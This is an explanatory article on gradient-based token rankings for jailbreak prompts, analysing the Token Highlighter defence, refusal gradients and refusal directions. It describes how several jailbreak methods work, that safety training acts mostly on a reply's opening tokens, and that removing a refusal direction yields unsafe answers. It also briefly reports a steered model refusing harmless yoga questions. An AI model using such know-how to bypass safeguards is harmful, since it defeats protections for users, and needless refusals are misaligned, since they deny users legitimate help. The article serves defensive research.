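# Gradient-based ranking of prompt tokens in jailbreaks: what affirmation and refusal gradients show, and what they do not

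## What does it mean to rank the tokens of a jailbreak prompt?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request, and others bury the request in fluent role-play. In both cases, it is hard to tell which parts matter just by reading the prompt. Gradient-based ranking is a quick way to find tokens (words or pieces of words) that may matter. It scores each token by how strongly small changes at that token affect the likelihood of one particular reply, such as "Sure" or "I cannot", and then sorts the tokens by score. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) bases a defence against jailbreaks on a ranking of this kind.

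### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) writes a prompt of T tokens as a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and d columns, where d is the length of each embedding. The model computes on X rather than on the text. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", but a row of X can change by any amount, however small, which makes it possible to take derivatives with respect to X.

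The user's words fill only some of those rows. A chat template surrounds them with control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and it usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Without that final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base model.

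These extra tokens affect refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models the same plainly harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the user's text. Removing the tokens lowered the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A ranking that covers only the user's words therefore omits tokens that contribute to refusal.

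After the last template token the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible start of its reply. It picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of these steps, as Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, writes it:

P(y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to differentiate. We can fix any string of words in advance as y, whether or not the model actually gives that reply, and compute the probability the model assigns to it. Such a string is called a target reply. Hu and colleagues use "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."

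### Why a few opening words stand in for the whole reply

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, but doesn't give it a particular habit of refusing. Developers add that habit afterwards by training the model on pairs of instructions and desired replies, and then usually on human preferences between replies. In this later training, the desired reply to a harmful request is a refusal.

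The resulting refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training acts mostly on the opening words of a response. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base models along the text of harmful answers, and found that the two diverged far more over the first few tokens than later on. They also forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Conversely, once the opening tokens of a harmful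 answer are in place, safety-trained models complete it more than half the time. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People do not write examples in which an assistant starts on a harmful answer and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still uses this as a working assumption, describing current safety training as concentrated on the first few output tokens.

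If the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, one can measure the probability of the opening without generating the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model family, they list the tokens that typically begin a refusal, add up their probabilities at the first position of the reply, and take the log-odds of the sum. For Llama-3-Instruct, the only token on the list is "I".

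In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested how selective such a list is, using questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. For Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", most of which start with the token being tested, so the high rates among refusals are a little less impressive than they look and the low rates among other replies are more informative.

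Compliant replies have no such typical opening. Among the replies that Epifantsev and colleagues did not class as refusals, the most common openings for Llama-3.1-8B were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, reports a similar spread for harmless requests, where the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. So although "I cannot" covers most of these models' refusals, "Sure" is only one of many ways to begin a compliant reply, and a model can be about to comply while giving it a low probability. The opening can also be misleading, because a reply may begin by declining and then supply the harmful content.

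### The gradient at one token, and three ways to score it

Fix a target reply y and write f(X) for log P(y | X). The gradient at token i,

gᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ,

is a vector as long as the embedding xᵢ. Each entry is the rate at which f changes as one coordinate of the embedding moves. If the embedding shifts by a small amount δ, then f changes by roughly gᵢ · δ, the dot product of the two. That is the first-order estimate, which treats the model as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of the actual prompt. One forward pass through the model gives f, and one backward pass gives gᵢ for all the tokens together, however many there are.

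A ranking needs one number per token, and gᵢ may have thousands of entries. The simplest reduction takes the length of the vector, its L2 norm:

influence score = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢd²)

Hu and colleagues score each token by the length of the gradient of f at that token. This length equals the largest first-order change in f that a step of length one could cause there, even if the step doesn't lead towards a real word. Because a length is never negative, a token at which the prompt pushes hard towards "Sure" can score the same as one at which it pushes hard away from it. For the same reason, differentiating the log-probability of an affirmative reply gives the same score as differentiating the affirmation loss, which is the negative of that log-probability.

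Gradient times embedding, gᵢ · xᵢ, gives each token a score that can be positive or negative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point, by analogy with explaining a linear model's prediction by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. Multiplying a token's embedding by a factor β between 0 and 1 changes f by −(1 − β) gᵢ · xᵢ, to first order. Shrinking the embedding should therefore make the target reply less likely if the score is positive and more likely if it is negative.

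The two scores can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose token A has embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3), and token B has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (−1, −1). A ranks first by gradient norm, with 3 against about 1.4. But A scores 0 by gradient times embedding, because its gradient is perpendicular to its embedding, while B scores −2. A small change perpendicular to A's embedding would have a large effect, but shrinking the embedding would have none, to first order.

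Both scores look only at the slope at the actual prompt, and the slope can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input X̃ (for text, typically all-zero embeddings) and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

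IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(X̃ + α(X − X̃)) dα

In the flat example, this gives x a score of 1, the full difference. Sundararajan and colleagues define a score for each coordinate; the dot product in the formula adds these into one signed number per token, as *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does. The scores of all the tokens add up to f(X) − f(X̃). This method takes more computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 gradient calls. *GRAINS* uses only 5 to 20 steps.

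### Sensitive to a token, or dependent on it

Most people want causal information from such a list, so the causal terms need definitions. A token is necessary if removing or replacing it, while keeping the rest of the prompt, makes the jailbreak fail. A set of tokens is jointly necessary if removing them together makes the jailbreak fail, even if removing any one of them may not. A sufficient change is an edit that by itself flips the outcome from answered to refused or the reverse.

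A customer writes to a restaurant's booking assistant, "A table for four this Friday, 9 October, at seven." The booking cannot go through without "seven", so "seven" is necessary. "This Friday" and "9 October" give the same date, so the assistant still has the date if either one is removed. Neither phrase is necessary on its own, but the two are jointly necessary because removing both leaves no date. If the outcome in question is a table at seven, replacing "seven" with "eight" is sufficient to change it.

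All three definitions compare the prompt with an altered prompt, whereas a gradient is computed at the actual prompt alone. The output is sensitive to a token at the actual prompt if a small movement of the token's embedding would change the probability of the target reply, and it depends on the token if the outcome would be different without it. Either can be true without the other. The output of the flat function, for example, depends entirely on x but is not sensitive to it at all.

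Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted the embeddings of prompts that had drawn harmful replies from five models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. They used random perturbations to estimate which way to move the embeddings, and continued until a moderation system rated the new replies as safe. This worked for nearly every flagged reply, typically within two steps. In every case, the adjusted embeddings were still closest to the original tokens, so converting them back to text would give the same prompt. The replies were highly sensitive to the embeddings, but because no token changed, the experiment cannot show which tokens the harmful replies had needed.

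Integrated gradients narrow this gap but do not close it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and the baseline at 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input at 1 and none to the input at 3. Yet setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so both are necessary by the removal test. Another attribution method, from the economics of cost-sharing, splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. How to divide credit is therefore partly a matter of convention, but whether the jailbreak still works without a given token is a factual question once one has decided what to put in the token's place and how to judge the reply.

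The number of runs required makes it hard to replace gradients with removal tests. A prompt of 50 tokens needs 50 runs to test removing each token singly and 1,225 more to test every pair. Testing every subset would take about 10¹⁵ runs. Each run requires generating a reply and judging whether it is harmful, and because models sample their replies, a careful test repeats each run several times.

A ranking can reduce the number of causal tests by suggesting which tokens to test first. Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients for this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored tokens by how far each favoured a preferred answer over a dispreferred one, then removed the top-ranked tokens as a group. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the model's preference for the good answer, and removing those with the most positive scores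 weakened it. This is encouraging, but the result concerns truthfulness rather than jailbreaks, and removing tokens as a group does not show which of them mattered. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that replacing tokens one at a time would have been finer-grained, but they judged that it would take too much computation. The same tradeoff applies to jailbreaks. Ranking the tokens takes one backward pass, while the causal tests take hundreds of runs or more, so it matters what the ranking can be trusted to show before those tests are run.

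## How does the affirmation gradient highlight tokens?

Token Highlighter, a defence by Hu and colleagues, ranks the tokens of each incoming prompt by the affirmation gradient, weakens the top-ranked ones, and has the model answer the weakened prompt. The idea came from earlier findings that a successful jailbreak often makes the model begin its answer with words like "Sure, here's". If a few tokens are mostly responsible for that opening, weakening them should make the model refuse again.

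### From a fixed reply to a weakened prompt

The method first computes the affirmation loss for the target reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The loss is about 4.6 when the model assigns that sentence a probability of one in a hundred, and it falls towards zero as the sentence becomes more likely. One backward pass then produces an influence score for each token in the user's query. The method does not score or change the template tokens around the query.

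Next, the method sorts the tokens by influence score and takes the top fraction, α, which Hu and colleagues call the critical set. In a step called soft removal, it multiplies the embedding of every token in this set by β, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the other embeddings unchanged. The model then generates its actual reply from the resulting embeddings.

For a prompt of 20 tokens with α = 0.25, the critical set holds 20 × 0.25 = 5 tokens. If the fifth-highest influence score is 3.1 and the sixth-highest is 3.0, the method shrinks the fifth token's embedding and leaves the sixth alone, although their scores barely differ. With β = 0.3, an embedding of (2, −1) becomes (0.6, −0.3), which points the same way but has 30% of the length. The model still receives 20 embeddings in the original order, and 15 of them are unchanged.

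The method weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak or a question about apple juice. A highlight therefore means only that a token outranks most others in the same prompt. A high score also doesn't guarantee that shrinking the token's embedding will have much effect, since the gradient may be perpendicular to the embedding.

Hu and colleagues considered deleting the top-ranked tokens. Earlier research had found that deletion lowers the success of jailbreaks but also makes answers to harmless questions considerably worse, so they chose to shrink the tokens' embeddings instead. They treat deletion as the extreme case β = 0, although a zeroed embedding, unlike a deleted token, still occupies a position in the prompt.

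### Results on two models from 2023

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and on Vicuna-7B-V1.5, a version of Llama 2 trained further on 70,000 shared conversations. They took 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and turned each into a jailbreak in six ways. GCG appends an optimised string of near-gibberish. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP automatically rewrite the instruction as fluent text. AIM wraps it in a hand-written role-play, and Manyshot precedes it with 32 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. The attack success rate is the share of replies that a classifier, LLaMA-Guard-2, labelled unsafe.

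To measure how the defence affects ordinary users, they tested the protected models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A protected model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. They set α to 0.25 for both models, and β to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2.

Token Highlighter reduced the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 0.730 to 0.142, but it also reduced the win rate from 0.772 to 0.698. Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.243 for the best competing defence, Gradient Cuff, a detector they also developed, but the results for the six individual attacks in their extended version average 0.408. Token Highlighter's rate is lower than either figure. Semantic Smoothing had a slightly lower attack success rate, 0.132, but its win rate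 was only 0.301. Token Highlighter therefore had the lowest attack success rate among the defences that kept the model useful.

The LLaMA-2 results are much less informative. Without any defence, only 11.5% of the jailbreaks worked, and most of those came from GCG. Token Highlighter cut the success rate to 1.8% and barely changed the win rate (from 0.763 to 0.747), but several competing defences also brought the success rate close to zero.

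Hu and colleagues also tested versions of two of the attacks that adapt to the defence. GCG optimised its suffix with the shrinking switched on, and TAP revised its prompts in response to the protected model's replies. Adapting raised GCG's success rate by 0.1 on Vicuna and 0.02 on LLaMA-2, and TAP's by 0.04 and 0.01. These increases are small, but they are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could gain, because the defence's developers also designed the adaptive attacks.

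The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on β. The extended version gives results on Vicuna for nine combinations of the two settings. Each cell below shows the average attack success rate, followed by the win rate.

| Share of tokens shrunk (α) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.142 / 0.698 | 0.463 / 0.751 | 0.597 / 0.772 |
| 0.50 | 0.080 / 0.588 | 0.335 / 0.733 | 0.545 / 0.757 |
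| 0.75 | 0.097 / 0.464 | 0.210 / 0.691 | 0.507 / 0.756 |

Shrinking more tokens, or shrinking them further, generally stops more jailbreaks but makes the model less useful. With a quarter of the tokens shrunk, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4, which shrinks them less, more than triples the attack success rate. At 0.5, the value that suited LLaMA-2, about 60% of the jailbreaks would succeed against Vicuna.

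The AIM prompts succeed 85% of the time with no defence, 88% at β = 0.5 and 85% at β = 0.4, but only 5% at β = 0.3. To first order, the log-probability of the fixed reply should change in proportion to 1 − β, which rises only from 0.6 to 0.7 in that last step. The success rate can still drop abruptly because each prompt stops working at some threshold and the AIM prompts all share one template. A defence this sensitive to β needs careful tuning, but Hu and colleagues mention no separate set of prompts for choosing β, and their headline result is the top-left cell of the grid.

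They also combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a defence that adds a system prompt telling the model to answer responsibly. With Self Reminder alone, Vicuna had an attack success rate of 0.427 and a win rate of 0.684. Adding Token Highlighter at β = 0.5 lowered these to 0.362 and 0.653. At β = 0.3, the combination blocked almost all attacks, with a success rate of 0.023, but the model became considerably less useful, with a win rate of 0.536.

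### How much of this is due to the ranking?

None of these results shows that it matters which tokens the method shrinks. A jailbreak might fail whenever something disturbs a quarter of its tokens, and then the gradient would be an expensive way of choosing them. Hu and colleagues therefore added a baseline, Random Soft Removal, which shrinks randomly selected tokens. It is their only evidence that the ranking itself contributes anything. The main paper describes the comparison in words and a plot. Hu and colleagues give the numbers in the extended version, here for Vicuna:

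| Attack | No defence | Random tokens shrunk | Top-ranked tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| PAIR | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| TAP | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Manyshot | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| AIM | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.730 | 0.550 | 0.142 |
| Win rate | 0.772 | 0.743 | 0.698 |

Random shrinking accounts for about three tenths of the total fall in the average, 0.18 out of 0.59. For GCG and Manyshot it accounts for more than half. The Manyshot prompts in this experiment also contained GCG strings, so both results may reflect how fragile optimised gibberish is. Random shrinking does little against the fluent prompts of AutoDAN and AIM, while shrinking the top-ranked tokens stops nearly all of them. Differences of that size are far too large to be chance with 100 prompts per attack, even though Hu and colleagues ran each experiment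 with a single random seed. On LLaMA-2, the averages were 0.030 for random tokens and 0.018 for top-ranked ones, or 18 and 11 successes out of 600, which are too few to conclude much.

So the ranking does pick out sets of tokens whose shrinking hurts these jailbreaks more than shrinking a random set would. The size of the advantage is harder to establish, because shrinking the ranked tokens also lowers the win rate further, to 0.698 against 0.743, so they seem to matter more to ordinary prompts as well. A fairer comparison would hold usefulness fixed, and two cells in the grid come close to the random baseline's win rate. With a quarter of the tokens shrunk at β = 0.4, the ranked set has a win rate of 0.751 and an attack success rate of 0.463. With half shrunk, the figures are 0.733 and 0.335. The attack success rate for random tokens is 0.550, so the ranked set's advantage in these two cells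 is roughly 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 at the headline setting. The comparison is rough, since the description of the random baseline gives neither its α nor its β, but it suggests that part of the headline gap comes from disturbing the prompt more.

The location of the shrunk tokens is another possible explanation. In the GCG examples that Hu and colleagues print, every highlighted token lies in the gibberish suffix, whereas a random selection is spread over the suffix and the harmful request. Five random tokens from the suffix might work as well as the five with the highest scores. If so, the ranking would identify the right region of the prompt but not the right tokens within it. A random baseline confined to the jailbreak text would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

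Even a perfect version of the comparison would not show whether the top-ranked token matters more than the fifth, because it tests whole sets of tokens. In the 20-token prompt, shrinking five tokens together might stop the jailbreak because one of them was necessary, because several were jointly necessary, or because the model could no longer make sense of the text. LLaMA-Guard-2 only checks whether the reply is unsafe, so a confused answer and a refusal both count as successes for the defence.

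The choice of target reply seems to make little difference to the defence. Hu and colleagues tried two alternatives to the usual sentence, another sentence that begins with "Sure" and just the words "Here is". The attack success rate on Vicuna was 0.142, 0.143 and 0.145 for the three versions, and on LLaMA-2 it ranged from 0.018 to 0.022. However, similar success rates could come from different sets of tokens, and they do not report how far the highlighted sets overlap. All three target replies are also affirmative, so the test does not show whether a refusing reply would highlight the same tokens.

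### Newer models

LLaMA-2 and Vicuna both date from 2023. The most useful rerun is by the same three researchers. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, propose a different defence and use Token Highlighter as a baseline for it. They collected jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and Manyshot, and kept only those that had succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defence is 1.00 for every model. With Token Highlighter in place, the rates were:

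| Model | Attack success rate | Win rate with the defence | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 0.76 | 79.13% | 79.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 80.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 84.60% | 86.83% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.25 | 87.39% | 87.14% |
| Average | 0.48 | 82.91% | 83.15% |

Almost half of the jailbreaks still worked, whereas on Vicuna the success rate under the defence was about a fifth of the original. These results probably understate what the method can do, because the researchers tuned Token Highlighter to match the attack success rate of their own new defence, which averaged 0.51, and the almost unchanged win rates suggest they could have shrunk the tokens more. The large differences between models are more informative, because they mean that a result on one model is a poor guide to the next. The comparison doesn't include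 soft removal of random tokens, so for these four models there is no evidence that choosing tokens by gradient works better than choosing them at random.

A possible explanation of why the shrinking works, offered in *Attention Slipping*, is that weakening the suffix restores the model's attention to the harmful request, and the model then refuses. Attention here is a set of weights, computed inside the model, that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Hu and colleagues measured the model's attention to the harmful request just before it produces the first token of its reply, and divided this by the attention the same request gets with no jailbreak text around it. As GCG optimised its suffix against Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. When they applied Token Highlighter to GCG prompts and shrank the tokens more strongly, the ratio rose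 again and fewer attacks succeeded.

This is plausible, but the attention ratio and the success rate both change with the strength of the defence, so their moving together doesn't establish that one causes the other. The explanation also isn't specific to the gradient. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters at random, produced the same pattern, and so did replacing randomly chosen tokens of the jailbreak text with a placeholder. As more tokens were masked, the success rate fell and attention returned to the request.

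Chen, a co-author of the original paper, returned to the method in 2026 and presented it as a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a system's output changes when its input does. His evaluation again uses only Vicuna-7B-V1.5, with the same implementations of the attacks and defences, and leaves out the random baseline. The newest models in any of these tests came out in 2024, so whether the ranking still helps on current models is an open question.

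### The highlights as explanations

Hu and colleagues also call the method interpretable because, whenever the model refuses, the method can show which tokens it weakened. Their evidence is three harmful requests, each in a GCG version and a TAP version. All the highlights in the GCG versions fall in the suffix, while those in the TAP versions fall on parts of the disguise, such as an assigned role, a made-up writing task, or an instruction to begin with "Sure".

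These highlights look sensible, but the examples are few and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. Two facts make the GCG result less surprising. The suffix is longer than the request in all three examples, so most of the highlights would fall in it by chance, though chance alone would be unlikely to put every highlight there in all three. GCG also builds its suffix by following the gradient of an affirmative reply, which is nearly the same quantity that the defence uses to find it. The TAP examples are a harder test, but almost any phrase in a long role-play can pass for part of the attacker's strategy, and there is no independent record of which phrases mattered to check the highlights against.

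IBM's published demonstration, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, shows the scores from running the ranking step on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one of the GCG prompts from the original paper. It combines the scores of the tokens in each word. Of the 23 words and punctuation marks, the top five all belong to the suffix, which agrees with the original claim if one highlights the top quarter. But in the next few places, "Others" and "Provide", both from the request itself, outrank several words of the suffix. The two lowest scores belong to "physical" and "harm", the words that make the request objectionable.

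The ranking also changes with the size of the units. When IBM's demonstration scores phrases instead of words, "Provide" moves from ninth out of 23 to second out of four, although that run also combines the token scores differently. In a separate role-play prompt of three sentences, the sentence containing the request scores highest (0.32), ahead of the one that assigns the role (0.21). Hu and colleagues' reading of their TAP examples would suggest that the role should stand out. These are only two prompts, but they show that the clear division in the printed examples doesn't always appear. IBM doesn't test whether either prompt gets a harmful answer from Qwen or whether shrinking the top-scoring words would prevent one.

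The highlights are harder to interpret on prompts without a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues looked at ordinary questions and undisguised harmful requests. In both cases the highlights fell on words such as "How", "What" and "Please", and on question marks and full stops. This makes sense for the affirmation gradient, because "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" is a natural response to a request but an odd one to a statement. The tokens that mark the text as a request should therefore affect the probability of that response. So some of the score reflects whether the prompt is a request, which has nothing to do with safety. This is also true for jailbreaks, since they contain requests too, and the method doesn't separate this part of the score from the rest.

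Despite this, Hu and colleagues recommend the highlights as a way to show users and developers which tokens were "more crucial to cause refusal responses". The score instead measures how strongly a token affects the probability of one affirmative sentence. Because compliant replies can open in many ways, that probability can change a good deal without any change in the probability of a refusal. When Token Highlighter turns a harmful answer into a refusal, the model refuses after the method has weakened the highlighted tokens. If the ranking has worked as intended, those tokens were helping to prevent the refusal, and its cause lies in the rest of the prompt, most likely the harmful request. If that request is undisguised, the highlighted token could be the full stop at the end. A developer could fairly conclude that the model refuses once the highlighted tokens are weakened, but it would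 be wrong to tell a user that those tokens caused the refusal.

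## What does a refusal gradient measure?

The affirmation gradient reflects refusal only indirectly, so one can instead differentiate a measure of refusal itself. Researchers use at least four such measures: the log-probability of a refusing opening, the contrast between refusing and complying openings, the projection of an internal activation onto a refusal direction, and the refusal loss, which is an estimate from sampled replies. The gradient of any of these could be called a refusal gradient, but they measure different things. The refusal loss, as its developers estimate it, also gives no scores for individual tokens.

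### The probability of a refusing opening

The simplest refusal gradient changes only the target reply. For a refusing reply r, such as "I cannot help with that", the gradient at token i is

gᵢ = ∂ log P(r | X) / ∂xᵢ

and its length, or its dot product with the embedding, scores the token as before. A fixed sentence mixes the decision to refuse with the choice of words, however. If a token makes "I can't" more likely and "I cannot" less likely by the same amount, it affects the score for "I cannot" even though a refusal is exactly as likely as before.

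The log-odds measure from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reduces this problem, because it covers every refusal that begins with a listed token. If R is the set of listed tokens, then

p = Σ P(t | X), summed over t in R
log-odds = log p − log(1 − p)

Differentiating p, log p or the log-odds ranks the tokens of a given prompt in the same order, because the three gradients differ only by a factor that all the tokens share. That factor depends on p. At p = 0.99, the gradient of the log-odds is 100 times that of log p, so comparing raw scores between prompts makes little sense.

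The result depends on which tokens are in R. Epifantsev and colleagues chose the first tokens of each model's most frequent refusals. Because refusals were rare, the percentages given earlier make these lists look more selective than they are. Llama-3.1-8B produced 3,713 refusals and 32,967 other replies, so about 87% of its replies beginning with "I" were refusals. Qwen3-8B produced only 375 refusals and 28,969 other replies, so only about 60% of its replies beginning with "I" or "As" were refusals. On questions like these, a token that makes "As" more likely in Qwen3-8B may just raise the probability of an ordinary answer that starts with "As".

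### Refusing words against complying words

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare a set of refusing tokens, R, with a set of complying tokens, C. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token t in its vocabulary a raw score z_t, called a logit. The contrast between the two sets is

log Σ exp(z_t) over R − log Σ exp(z_t) over C

At the model's output, this contrast equals the log of the ratio between the two sets' probabilities. Its gradient at a prompt token is therefore the gradient of the refusing words' log probability minus the gradient of the complying words' log probability, and a token can score highly because of either term. Suppose the refusing words have a total probability of 0.2 and the complying words 0.1. If a change to the prompt halves the complying words' probability, and the lost probability goes to openings in neither set,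 such as "The", the contrast rises by log 2, or about 0.69, even though the probability of a refusing opening is still 0.2.

Weng and colleagues compute the contrast before and after each step inside the model to find which steps raise it more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They do not use it to rank prompt tokens. Each layer of the model has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each position separately. A step might raise the refusing words because it has large effects on the output generally, so they repeat the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies and divide the total increase for the refusing words by the median increase for the controls.

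Across 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, this ratio was 1.10 for the MLP steps of the base models and 4.20 after tuning. For the attention steps, it rose from 0.77 to 1.63. So the refusing words barely stood out from the controls until the models had learned to refuse. The same check would be useful for token rankings. If a prompt token ranks first for the refusing words and also for most of the control vocabularies, the model's output is probably sensitive to it in general, and its rank is weak evidence of an effect specific to refusal.

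Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed word set may capture both refusal and habits of phrasing, and control vocabularies can't separate the two. They therefore rebuilt the measure in four ways for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. In all eight combinations of model and measure, the MLP steps favoured refusal much more strongly just before the visible answer than at three points during the reasoning.

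This timing matters for any gradient computed from a fixed refusal. A reasoning model normally starts to reason directly after the prompt, so a refusal placed there is in the wrong position. The refusal should come after the reasoning, but then the token scores depend on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

### A direction inside the model

A measure taken from the model's activations doesn't need a list of words. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi and colleagues recorded these vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token that follows the user's text. Then they subtracted the averages:

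r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate for r. The candidates were tested on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and the one that controlled refusals best was kept. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change as little as possible.

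The chosen direction was then tested on new prompts in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed from every layer and position, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A word list has no comparable support, because nobody can change the model's decision by setting the probability of "I".

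To turn the direction into a token score, one scales r to length one, written r̂, and projects onto it the activation h at the last position of the prompt:

R(X) = r̂ · h(X)
gᵢ = ∂R / ∂xᵢ

This gives one vector per token. A positive gradient times embedding means that, to first order, the token's current embedding pushes the activation towards refusal.

It's less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, so r may partly encode that a request is harmful, as well as the model's tendency to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises their result as showing that a model can comply with a jailbreak while still representing it as harmful. A token could therefore matter a lot for recognising harm but very little for refusing.

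Epifantsev and colleagues instead computed the direction from prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had answered. They compared open-ended hazardous questions with multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which the models almost never refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts, so the direction tracked refusal well. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was much smaller and noisier, with only 67 refused questions in the sample, although that model also almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

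Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction from each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that these directions differ. Those for refusals on safety grounds are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities. Adding any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* also summarises, found families of directions that can control refusal. Arditi and colleagues report that removing the single direction from Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without the default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. This gradient would give too low a score to a token that affects refusal in some other way.

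### Tracing refusal back to earlier features

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *finding features causally upstream of refusal*, used the gradient of R to look for the concepts that lead a model to refuse. In Gemma-2-2b-it, they took the refusal direction from layer 15 and differentiated R with respect to the activations at layer 5. They described those activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of features, each with its own direction and often a recognisable meaning. They scored each feature at each token as d · ∇R, where d is the feature's direction, and summed the scores over the prompt's tokens.

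They wrote three harmless prompts that they expected to be close to refusal, though the model answered all three. For a request about hugging a person, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the most negative ones included greetings and social gestures. The top features concerned infectious disease and death for a question about testing a new bacterium, and scams for one about getting a client to pay. Adding one of the top features to every prompt token at layer 5 made the model refuse, for reasons that matched the feature. For example, the model objected to creating a dangerous pathogen when the infectious disease feature was added.

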